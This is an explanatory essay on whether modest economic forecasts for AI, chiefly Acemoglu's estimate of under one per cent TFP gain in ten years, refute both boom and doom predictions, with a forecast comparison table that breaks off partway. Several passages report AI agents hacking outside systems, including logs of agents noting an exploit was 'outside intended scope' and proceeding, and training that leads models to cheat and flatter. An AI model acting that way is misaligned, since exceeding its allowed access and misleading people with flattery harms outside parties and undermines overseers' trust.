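# Do modest economic forecasts for AI refute both the boom and the doom?

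## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Some economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to add only about one per cent to output over ten years. The argument from modest forecasts is that so small an effect discredits two well-known predictions. One is the boom story, that AI will soon raise economic growth far above its historical rate. The other is the doom story, that AI may kill very many people or permanently take control from humanity. Most of the numbers come from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Most of the people who quote them are critics of the AI industry, though the head of Microsoft's AI division also quoted them in October 2026.

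### Output, productivity and growth

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, with price changes taken out. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers get more equipment, or because the same workers with the same equipment produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP) isolates the second cause, and economists calculate it as a remainder:

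growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of hours)

In rich countries, capital receives roughly a third of income and labour roughly two thirds. If output grows by 3 per cent in a year, the stock of capital by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, then TFP grows by 3 − 1 − 0.7, or about 1.3 per cent. Labour productivity grows by 2 per cent, which is 0.7 percentage points more than TFP because each worker has more equipment.

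The US economy has grown by a little over 2 per cent a year since 2000, and Japan and most of western Europe have grown more slowly. US labour productivity usually rises by 1.5 to 2 per cent a year, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for less than half of that.

Acemoglu's forecast is small compared with these rates. The abstract of his paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", reprinted in Language Log's *Macroeconomics of AI?*, puts the total gain in TFP over ten years at no more than 0.71 per cent, and at less than 0.55 per cent once he allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. His GDP forecast is higher because it also counts the equipment that firms would buy. A passage from MIT Technology Review, quoted by Greenspun (2025), gives it as a total of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years. On these forecasts, AI would add less than one year's ordinary growth to the US economy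 over the decade.

Believers in a boom disagree widely about its size. In *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda*, Acemoglu (2024) puts the more moderate estimates at upwards of 1 to 2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Two extra points would roughly double the US growth rate and leave the economy about 21 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, compared with at most 1.6 per cent in Acemoglu's own estimate. The extreme version is explosive growth, in which world output grows by at least 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output multiplies almost fourteenfold in a decade. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) collects industry leaders' predictions of when the necessary technology will arrive. Elon Musk said in December 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive in 2026, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects it around 2029.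 Definitions of AGI vary, but most people mean AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans do.

The doom story reached a wide public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out the fear in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

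Writers often count a third prediction, mass unemployment, as doom too, but it needs to be treated separately from extinction. A productivity forecast is directly relevant to jobs, because employers cut workers when each one can produce more, while its relevance to extinction is much less obvious.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. AI will add only about one per cent to output over the next ten years, and productivity statistics show no clear AI effect so far.
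2. If AI capable of producing a boom existed or were near, the forecasts would be much higher or the statistics would already have moved.
3. So no such AI exists, and none is near.
4. Only AI about as capable as the boom requires could kill very many people or take control from humanity.
5. So the doom story deserves no more belief than the boom story.

This is a reconstruction, since people who argue this way seldom write down more than a sentence or two of it. They usually leave out step 4, on which the case against doom entirely depends. Economists can defend steps 1 to 3 with economic evidence. Step 4 is a claim about what it takes to do enormous harm, which a forecast of output doesn't measure, so it needs support from elsewhere, such as "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

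### Who argues this way

Acemoglu came closest to making the full argument in December 2024. He starts with the belief that AGI is just around the corner, and presents boom and doom as rival opinions about what would follow: riches beyond anyone's dreams, or superintelligent machines as "our masters". He then finds no break with the past in the economy. Radiologists, paralegals, journalists and drivers still have work, and he expects AI to replace about 5 per cent of what humans do within a decade. He leaves the reader to conclude that both opinions have lost the premise they share. He concedes that breakthroughs may come sooner than he expects, but points out that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

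Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, uses the same material in a different order. In his May 2026 article for the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he calls fears of an AI "job apocalypse" "just as speculative as fears of AI-induced extinction". His reason is that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, are unreliable. In his account, they produce plausible text without any grasp of what is true, and linking them into "agents" multiplies their errors. He brings in productivity only afterwards, to support the point about jobs. Automation destroys jobs by raising productivity, he writes, and "that is not happening with AI": there are no measurable gains in the economy as a whole, most companies see no return on their spending, and in one study AI slowed programmers down by 19 per cent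 while they believed it had sped them up.

Scherer assumes that extinction is speculative and uses it as the standard for judging job loss. He does not infer from the productivity data that extinction is unlikely. Even if all his evidence about firms and programmers is right, it gives no reason to lower an estimate like Hubinger's. Calling extinction speculative does not contradict that estimate either, since a person can consider a claim speculative and still give it a one in ten chance of being true.

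Acemoglu's own statements on safety mostly leave out productivity. His August 2024 article, which the Oman Observer ran as *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), cites no economic figures. In it, he calls AGI "highly unlikely", complains that people treat AI systems as if they had personalities, and says that what matters is who controls the technology and for what ends. The summary by MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* (2024), mentions only power and control.

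It is unclear exactly what Acemoglu's best-known dismissal covers. In a June interview for Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, he was asked how much of the talk about AI was brainless. "About 80%," he said, explaining that he meant speculative or close to fictional. The examples in the interview are loose talk about capitalism, "technofeudalism" and AI that automates every job; extinction is not mentioned. Acemoglu also criticised sceptics when he spoke to Fortune again in August. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he said that you must "have your head in the sand" to think that AI is a "stochastic parrot", a machine that only strings likely words together. Scherer had described AI in similar terms three months earlier. Acemoglu and Scherer both cite weak productivity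 gains, but they hold nearly opposite opinions of what AI can do.

He does think AI is dangerous. In an undated article excerpted by MIT News, he ranks it among "the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced", though mainly for what it may do to people's ability to learn and share knowledge, and he has signed public statements about its risks. His most direct comment on loss of control dates from September 2026, after agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside systems. In the article that the Korea Times published as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), he writes that he sees no "compelling evidence" that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". But he complains that companies train them badly, rewarding them for user approval, test scores and completed tasks, which leads to cheating and flattery. Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada*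 (2026) reports his comparison with a car that has an impressive engine but no working steering or brakes.

Scherer treats unreliability as a reason to discount catastrophe, whereas Acemoglu sees it as the source of the danger. The economist Joshua Gans noticed that this is close to the position Acemoglu means to oppose. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) replies that AI safety researchers have long worried about systems that pursue a badly specified target by unauthorised means, and that this worry is behind Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences. Those researchers fear systems that are both superintelligent and distorted. Gans is optimistic that people can learn to manage such systems, and objects that Acemoglu's remedy, confining AI to narrow and safe domains, would stifle experimentation. Neither man appeals to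 a growth forecast on this question.

The forecast returned to the news in October 2026, when Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, posted a summary of a recent essay by Acemoglu on X. According to Asianet Newsable's *Will AI Take Your Job?* (2026), he repeated the estimates that AI will replace about 5 per cent of what humans do within a decade and add roughly 1.5 per cent to GDP. Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* quotes the summary as saying "AI isn't in the productivity statistics yet." Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* reports that the post concluded that public worry about jobs is "overblown" and that companies should build AI that makes workers better at what they do. None of these reports mentions Suleyman saying anything about catastrophe.

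Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist at Benchmark, supplied the dismissal of doom in his reply. Asianet Newsable quotes him calling AI doomerism "the mirror image of the positive hyperbole" and saying that the two feed each other. He cited no figures, and his example was the promise to cure cancer within three years, which he thinks is false. Together, the two posts combine Acemoglu's numbers with a dismissal of doom, so a reader can find the full argument from modest forecasts in them, although neither man made it. Gurley's point is about tone. Refuting a premise of the boom would also remove support for the doom if both relied on that premise, but not if they shared only a style of exaggeration.

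There are reasons to take Suleyman's endorsement lightly. The essay appeared in a magazine that Microsoft AI pays for, according to the page for *The Humanist Review of AI, Issue 01* at The Library Project, a Dublin bookshop. In May, Suleyman had predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, and a Carnegie Endowment chart of the jobs debate places him among "the alarmed" and Acemoglu among "the patient". Acemoglu is more careful with the number than the people who repeat it. Inc. Russia reports that he calls it a rough estimate in the essay, and Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025) reports an interview in which he said of his figures that "these are just guesses".

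### Four forms of the argument

This argument takes at least four forms, each a different inference. Evidence against one may not count against the others, so each needs its own test.

The numbered steps set out the near-AGI form of the argument, which holds that both the boom and the doom need near-general AI, and that low forecasts show such AI is not close. Acemoglu makes the claim about the boom. He told Lichtenberg in June that for huge gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI". In the 2025 interview in Business Today, he said he expects no present occupation to vanish within five or ten years, and he challenged the "AGI believer", who he said must have in mind a list of those that will.

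But some believers have no such list. Tao Lin, who works on AI safeguards at Anthropic, said in November 2026 that he expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in almost every field around the end of 2027. He expects mass unemployment much later, because companies need time to deploy AI and to build robots. Lin spoke only for himself, and Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026) reports his view in order to mock it. He may well be wrong about 2027, but his position is coherent. For some years he and Acemoglu predict the same unremarkable labour market, so labour market data from those years can't show which of them is right.

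The argument can also be circular. Acemoglu takes existing estimates of which tasks AI can affect and how much it saves on each, then calculates what they imply for the whole economy. Anyone who cites the low result as proof that AI will remain limited is assuming the conclusion, because that limit was already in the estimates. This form of the argument therefore depends on whether the forecast contains any information about future capability beyond its inputs, and on how quickly near-general AI would affect economic output if it arrived.

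Scherer's article is closer to the inflated-capability form of the argument. It reasons that companies claim their systems can do a great deal, but the gains are missing from the data, so the claims must be false. This has some force, because firms have a strong financial reason to adopt a tool that works, and the longer they use one without visible gain, the more reason there is to doubt it. But output statistics reflect how much the systems are used, which can lag far behind what they can do. In the essay that Inc. Russia summarises, Acemoglu writes that central power stations opened in New York and London in 1881, yet only half of factories and homes had electricity in the 1920s. Factory statistics from 1900 would have been poor evidence that electric motors did not work. Acemoglu adds that AI models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but he keeps his forecast because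 few applications are both easy to install and able to change how firms produce. If his forecast can stay the same while capability improves, it is a poor measure of capability. A proper test would measure directly what the systems can do, and separately track how many firms use them and for what.

The investor form of the argument relies on evidence from financial markets. Its proponents argue that if people with money at stake expected a boom or a catastrophe, interest rates and share prices would reflect that, and they reflect neither. This form doesn't depend on productivity forecasts, so it could succeed even if Acemoglu's number turned out to be far too low. It is hard to combine with the other forms, because many critics of the industry think investors do expect a boom. Scherer describes the US economy as "an enormous unhedged bet on rapid AI transformation", with eight technology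 companies making up nearly 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Someone who thinks investors believe in the boom cannot also cite their disbelief as evidence against it. Testing the argument requires comparing actual prices with what they would be if investors expected either outcome.

The distraction form of the argument is that talk of abundance and extinction draws public attention away from jobs, inequality and corporate power. Scherer argues that politicians who accept the premise of imminent transformation end up debating policy on the industry's terms. Acemoglu wrote in the Oman Observer article that talk of superintelligence helps the industry attract talent and investment. In Prospect, the complaint is that people inside the industry, boosters and doomers alike, are believed too easily, while critics get a hearing only as sceptics. Even if all of this is true, extinction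 could still be a serious possibility, because a claim that suits somebody's interests may be correct. This form of the argument also needs evidence that concern about extreme outcomes crowds out concern about ordinary ones, and some people hold both concerns. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), for example, Garrison Lovely treats the existential risks of AI as real and concludes that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power.

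### Alexander's objection and the best reply to it

The sharpest attack on the distraction form of the argument predates the productivity forecast. In 2021 Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that people should fear what AI already is and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten with *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. He reduces the article to the inference that because AI is dangerous now, it cannot be dangerous later. He says nobody would accept this reasoning about the climate, since hurricanes today are no reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100. He adds that Acemoglu stressed job losses most among the present harms, but Acemoglu's own research had found little sign of them, with no discernible effect on employment or wages across occupations and industries. He also thinks superintelligence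 is a different kind of problem from the misuse of a tool, because it would create a new class of actor whose ethics people only partly control.

The objection is logically sound, but it applies less strongly to the argument from modest forecasts than to its original target. Present harm is no evidence against future harm, whereas a small economic effect today is at least weak evidence about the effect a few years from now, because most things change gradually.

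The best reply is in Acemoglu's 2024 article in the Oman Observer, which does not mention Alexander. Acemoglu supposes that AGI arrives at some date, say 2040, and that AI systems do not act on their own until then. In the year before that date, AI is already extremely capable, but people still control it, perhaps through a single firm that he calls Corporation X. That firm could destroy democracy and enslave people if it wanted to. It might do much the same unintentionally, by enriching itself until inequality broke the political system. Safeguards inside the models would not help, since the firm could use its own technology as it liked, and competition from a second such firm might make matters worse. The threat that people attribute to AGI would therefore arrive before AGI does. Solving the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) would not remove that threat,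 but stronger democratic control over companies and governments would help.

This gives a reason to deal with human power first that does not rest on the inference Alexander ridiculed. One weak point is the assumption that AI systems stay passive until T. Acemoglu guards against this objection by stipulating that if AI starts acting on its own earlier, that earlier day counts as T. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* quotes logs in which the agents noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and went ahead. Either T has already passed, well before AGI, or AI becomes autonomous gradually and there is no last safe year in which humans hold all the control.

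The reply also does not support the argument from modest forecasts. The reply depends on AI being powerful enough to let one company enslave a population, and it presents this as the most immediate danger on the way to AGI. Anyone who accepts it has reason to worry about catastrophe sooner, and from less capable systems than step 4 requires.

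## How does a task-based model arrive at less than one per cent in ten years?

The forecast in step 1 of the argument comes from multiplying four numbers. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) took three of them from other researchers' studies and calculated the fourth from US national accounts. The published paper estimates a TFP gain of at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, or 0.53 per cent after adjusting for hard tasks. His April 2024 draft had slightly higher figures of 0.71 and 0.55 per cent.

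### The model and its four channels

Acemoglu uses a task-based model, in which the economy makes a single final good out of a long list of tasks. People do some of the tasks and capital (machines and software) does the rest, and firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. He lines the tasks up by how large an advantage people have over machines, so that capital does everything below a certain cut-off and people do everything above it. In simplified form, output is

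Y = ( Σ y(z)^((σ − 1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ − 1))

where y(z) is the amount of task z that gets done and the sum runs over all tasks. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, meaning how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Acemoglu sets it at about 0.5, following a 2021 estimate by the economist Anders Humlum. Below one, scarce tasks hold back the whole.

AI can raise productivity in this model through four channels:

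- Automation moves the cut-off, so that software takes over tasks people used to do, such as summarising text or classifying data.
- Task complementarity makes people better at tasks they still do. A programmer who no longer writes standard routines, for example, has more time for planning and testing.
- Deepening of automation improves the machines in tasks that machines already do, such as inventory control.
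- New tasks are kinds of work or products that did not exist before.

The forecast includes only automation and task complementarity. Acemoglu leaves out deepening, arguing that generative AI affects different tasks from the ones that robots and earlier software took over. He agrees that new tasks could matter more than savings on old ones, but he leaves useful new tasks out of the forecast and makes a separate, rougher calculation for harmful ones.

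### Hulten's theorem

To get from savings on single tasks to the whole economy, Acemoglu relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes, the gain in aggregate productivity equals the affected activities' share of the economy times their average cost saving:

growth of TFP = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If a task accounts for 5 per cent of GDP and AI makes it 10 per cent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.5 per cent.

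The calculation can be this simple even though a cheaper task also changes prices and sends workers elsewhere. If markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output, workers and machines are already where they are worth most. The last worker in one job then produces about as much value as he would in another, so moving him gains almost nothing.

The theorem's shortcut is accurate for small changes in productivity but poor for large ones. Suppose there are only two tasks, each taking half of all spending, and AI makes workers 10 per cent more productive at one of them. The theorem gives a gain of 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exact gain is 4.8 per cent to one decimal place, whether workers stay in their tasks or move to the best new arrangement. If AI doubled their productivity instead, the theorem would give 50 per cent, while the exact gain would be 33 per cent if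 nobody moved and 37 per cent if they did. Acemoglu's changes are small, so other parts of his forecast are more open to doubt than the approximation.

The theorem also treats a 10 per cent saving the same way whether AI replaces people or helps them, so he doesn't have to estimate how often each will happen, which he couldn't do from the available data.

### Where the four numbers come from

Exposure is the share of work that AI could in principle perform or speed up. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, first published in 2023. They had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, by how much of each task AI could do: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. Acemoglu used a version of their index that allows for software that developers might later build on top of language models, so it already includes some progress.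 He counted only the tasks rated above one half, grouped tasks into occupations, and weighted the occupations by their total US wages in 2019 to 2022. The result is 20 per cent, which he treats as a share of GDP.

Acemoglu next estimates what share of the exposed tasks would be profitable to automate. He uses a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, which covered only computer vision, the software that interprets images. It found that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of the exposed vision tasks within ten years, while for the others the system would cost more than it saved. Acemoglu applies the 23 per cent to all exposed tasks, including writing, programming and office work. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 per cent of the economy, which is the source of the claim that AI will affect about 5 per cent of what people do.

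He concedes in a footnote that this is "not an innocuous step" and that he has no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI. It is the weakest step in the calculation, because the 23 per cent comes from a different technology with different costs and removes more than three quarters of the possible gain. If all the exposed tasks were worth automating, the same calculation would give a TFP gain of 2.9 per cent.

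The savings come from two experiments published in 2023. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave white-collar workers short writing jobs, such as press releases, and those with access to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) finished about 40 per cent faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a customer service company that introduced an AI assistant. Its staff resolved problems about 14 per cent faster on average, though the best fifth did not improve. Acemoglu averages the two and gets a saving of 27 per cent. He ignores quality, which rose by 18 per cent in the writing experiment and fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount in the customer service one.

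Acemoglu left a third experiment out of the average. Sida Peng and colleagues found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, built a simple web server 55.8 per cent faster. Acemoglu thought the task too well defined, and too close to what the tool had learned in training, to represent other work.

Saving 27 per cent of labour does not cut total costs by 27 per cent, since firms also pay for buildings and equipment. Labour makes up 53.5 per cent of costs in the industries concerned, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 per cent. The whole forecast is then

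0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

which is less than 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu tried more generous inputs. With the programming experiment in the average, the gain is 0.89 per cent. If the cost of computer vision falls by 10 per cent a year, firms could profitably automate 30 per cent of exposed tasks instead of 23, and the gain is about 0.9 per cent.

He still regards 0.66 per cent as an upper bound. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small firms, which do many of the exposed tasks, tend to adopt slowly. Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and he cites research in which digital technologies bring little benefit for at least the first 20 years. He does not estimate how much either obstacle would lower the figure.

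*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the savings figures in Acemoglu's four-part product with newer experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. AI made the workers in these experiments 1.81 times as productive, and each further year of model progress cut the time per task by another 8 per cent. On these figures, a worker halfway through the decade would need about 64 per cent less time than one without AI. Replacing Acemoglu's 27 per cent with 64 and keeping his other inputs raises the TFP gain to about 1.6 per cent. That is more than double his forecast but still far short of a boom. Better performance on the same 4.6 per cent of the economy can't produce a boom, so any much larger forecast has to assume that AI affects far more of the work.

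### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The experiments tested AI on work that suits it, and Acemoglu doubts that the results carry over to other work. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Examples are boiling an egg and checking the identity of someone locked out of a computer system. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on the patient's history and no large, reliable record of correct diagnoses exists. He argues that AI has to learn such hard tasks by copying people, and that it will tend to perform about as well as the average person it copies.

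To measure how much exposed work is easy, a research assistant sorted verbs, activities and a sample of 500 tasks by hand, and a statistical model extended the sorting to all 4,089 exposed tasks. By wages, 73 per cent of the work came out as easy. Acemoglu knew of no data on savings in hard tasks, so he took half of the customer service result, or 7 per cent, which is about a quarter of what he assumes for easy ones. After the adjustment for labour's share of costs, the savings are 14.4 per cent on easy tasks and 3.7 per cent on hard ones:

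(0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53 per cent

The 7 per cent is a guess, but it has little effect on the total. The total would be 0.48 per cent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, and would return to 0.66 per cent if it saved as much on them as on easy ones.

### From productivity to GDP

With hours worked unchanged, rearranging the formula for TFP growth shows what extra equipment adds to GDP:

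growth of GDP = growth of TFP + (capital's share × growth of capital)

Acemoglu first assumes that capital grows in proportion to output. The GDP gain is then the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share. He puts that share at 0.43 for US private business, so he divides by 0.57. For his higher estimates, he uses a fuller model from his earlier work with Pascual Restrepo, in which automation leads firms to invest more.

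| Gain over ten years | TFP | GDP, capital grows in step with output | GDP, large investment response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All affected tasks gain equally | 0.66% | 1.16% | 1.56% |
| Hard tasks gain about a quarter as much | 0.53% | 0.93% | 1.40% |

The roughly 1.5 per cent that Suleyman repeated in October 2026 therefore comes from the case with a large investment response, which Acemoglu treats as an upper bound. That case assumes that all the new investment happens within the ten years and that capital does not become more expensive as firms demand more of it. He adds that the extra GDP doesn't make consumers better off, because people consume less to fund the investment.

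### New tasks that do harm

GDP counts whatever people pay for, including things they would be better off without. Acemoglu's examples are deepfakes, manipulative advertising, addictive social media and AI-assisted computer attacks, and he makes what he calls a very speculative attempt to quantify them.

Acemoglu starts with a 2023 experiment on US college students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. Users of TikTok and Instagram valued a month's access at $53 on average if their friends stayed on the platform. But they would have paid $19 a month to have everyone they knew, themselves included, leave it, because they used the platforms largely because others did. He concludes that every $53 of revenue comes with a net loss of $19 to users, a ratio of 0.36.

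For the size of such activities he adds up the revenues of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and Twitter, spending on computer security, and a guess at what attackers spend. This comes to about 2 per cent of US GDP. New harmful tasks on that scale would appear to raise GDP by 2 per cent while lowering welfare by 0.02 × 0.36, or 0.72 per cent. (One passage in the article misprints this as 0.072 per cent.)

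This is a useful warning that GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions, but it is a very weak forecast. The 2 per cent is the size of existing businesses, including all of Google's search advertising, and Acemoglu gives no evidence that AI will create harmful work on the same scale. He leaves the result out of his main estimates.

### What the forecast leaves out

The largest omission is science. If AI made research faster, every industry could benefit, including those where AI does none of the daily work. Acemoglu mentions Google DeepMind's AI systems that predict protein shapes and propose new crystals, but he excludes such gains because large advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". He offers no calculation to support this. He also assumes that nothing, including science or valuable new tasks, will improve the whole production process at once within the decade.

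Acemoglu leaves useful new tasks out of his estimate for three reasons: they are hard to measure, the industry concentrates on automation and making money from personal data, and society may need new institutions to benefit from them. He thinks AI could do much more good if developers aimed it at giving reliable information to nurses, teachers and electricians, but his estimate is low partly because he predicts they won't.

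Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, attacked Acemoglu's draft as soon as it appeared. In a Marginal Revolution post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calls the whole method misleading and says a different estimate would not repair it. His best point is that the method leaves out new goods. Hulten's theorem weights each saving by what people already spend, and nobody spends anything on a product that does not exist. A chatbot companion or a song generator therefore adds nothing to the total, however much people enjoy it. Cowen says the gains look small only because Acemoglu assumed AI would not do new things, and that he can't see the use of such an exercise.

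Cowen also expects AI to drive the least productive firms out of business, as foreign trade does, so that their workers and customers move to better ones. Acemoglu replied, in the MIT article, that moving workers around "typically generate[s] only small benefits" compared with the direct savings. Neither gives a figure, but Cowen is right that the theorem can't settle the matter, because it assumes that resources are already in their best use.

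Cowen asks what counts as new science. Better software engineering might, and AI already contributes to it. He adds that the forecast would be literally correct but misleading if large gains arrived in years 10 to 15. But he grants that the optimists have not shown large gains either.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for the missing channels in more detail. Electricity, machine tools and cheap steel mostly improved processes that machines already carried out, and they brought the fastest growth in US history. A forecast that left out this deepening of automation would have missed most of that growth. The transformer, the design behind chatbots, is also already improving work that machines do, by helping to train robots and detect credit card fraud. The essay suggests that a narrower title, about cost savings from automation, would have suited the paper.

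It also objects that Acemoglu took results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and held them fixed for ten years. It points out that few people in 2018 would have listed graphic design and creative writing among the jobs most exposed to AI. The objection is fair for the savings, which do stay fixed, but less fair for exposure, because the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues allowed for better software, though not for a much more capable kind of AI.

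Acemoglu has answered such criticism by telling MIT that he tried to be transparent about "what is included and what is not included", and that people may reasonably think the exclusions matter or the numbers are too low. That is a good defence of the paper, but it does not help those who use its result against the boom story. In his conclusion, Acemoglu lists a rapid revolution of the whole economy, perhaps close to a "singularity", as one possible effect of AI. He says he sees no evidence for it so far but can't completely rule it out, and that such effects "are not addressed in the current paper".

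### What Acemoglu says in 2026

The essay that Suleyman summarised appeared in July 2026. In it, according to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu writes that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20 per cent of work in the US economy. He expects firms to automate a quarter of those tasks within ten years, which again gives 5 per cent. Business Today reports that he calls this a "guesstimate" and expects manufacturing and construction to take longer because of the limits of robots and of AI's spatial and causal reasoning.

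The number is the same as in 2024, but the reason has changed. In the paper, the reduction from 20 to about 5 per cent came from the profitability of computer vision. In the essay, it comes from how slowly electricity and computers spread. Acemoglu already had the figure when he made the second argument, so the agreement between the two arguments provides less than the mild support it normally would. History also doesn't clearly support a reduction to a quarter. Electricity took some forty years to reach half of factories and homes, while ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users after two months.

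The summary of the essay also makes a stronger claim than the paper. In the paper, AI affects 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks and saves 27 per cent of the labour in them, or about 1.2 per cent of all labour. The summary has AI replacing people in 5 per cent of all work, which would save about four times as much. The paper's calculation does not support reading the 5 per cent as a forecast of lost jobs.

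Acemoglu illustrates the limits of automation with his own use of dictation software. He has used a speech recognition program called Dragon since 1997, when he developed problems with his hands. A recent version is advertised as 99 per cent accurate, but a single error can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every letter. When mistakes are serious and hard to spot, checking can use up much of the time that AI saves.

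Acemoglu was more willing to revise his estimates when Cowen questioned him on 15 July 2026. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he says he would now raise them "a little bit, but not radically". As in the essay, he contrasts the models' fast progress with the shortage of useful applications. He accepts that AI agents, which carry out long sequences of steps on their own, might change this. He says it "would be a game-changer" if they led within two or three years to off-the-shelf products for small and medium-sized firms.

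Cowen suggested that AI should add at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as computers did in the late 1990s. Over ten years that would be about 5 per cent, several times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu said he wished it were so, but pointed out that the computer boom followed some twenty years of investment, and that growth over the whole period from the 1970s to 2008 was unremarkable. He expects the same pattern between 2024 and 2034, with one or two very fast years and a modest total, so a single good year would not prove him wrong. Cowen said that he completely rejects the "crazy utopian or dystopian estimates". They disagree about whether AI will matter as much as computers did, but neither expects explosive growth.

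Acemoglu thinks only something close to AGI would completely change the forecast, and he told Lichtenberg in June that this makes AGI "really relevant for these productivity projections". He doubts that AGI is near, because current models can't sense the mood of a group or connect distant ideas, and they fail where human judgement is most valuable. His forecast is therefore for a decade without AGI. Someone who expects AGI before 2034 would need different inputs, and probably a different method too, since Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes.

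## Why do other economic forecasts come out ten times higher?

Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) compares this forecast with thirteen others published between 2023 and 2025. The two highest, at 18 and 30 points a year, come from models of explosive growth in which machines eventually do nearly all the work. The rest are below 3 points, but several are ten or twenty times as high as Acemoglu's.

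### The forecasts side by side

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs published the best-known high estimate in March 2023. Two months later, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek published a slightly higher one. In 2024, Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Simon Bunel estimated about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Francesco Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated four to nine times his figure. The low estimates include one in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and one from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress.

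The table converts ten-year totals into percentage points a year, with compounding. "History" marks forecasts from 2023 and 2024, which predate most of the AI systems now in use. A dash means there is no single figure to report.

| Forecast | Date | Measure | Period | Share of work affected | Saving or gain on that work | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 (history) | Labour productivity | Ten years after wide adoption | About 25% | – | 1.5 |
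| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 (history) | Labour productivity | Ten years | 60% | 30% | 1.7 |
| Goldman Sachs | October 2023 (history) | GDP | 2027 to 2034 | About 25% | – | 0.1, rising to 0.4 |
| Acemoglu | 2024 (history) | TFP | Ten years | 4.6% | 27% of labour | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 (history) | TFP | Ten years | – | – | 0.68 (median) |
| OECD | December 2024 (history) | TFP | Ten years | Varies by industry | 30% | 0.25 to 0.6 |
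| OECD, US and UK | June 2025 | Labour productivity | Ten years | Varies by industry | – | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | TFP | To 2035 | Just under 10%, rising | 25% of labour, rising to 40% | 0.15 |
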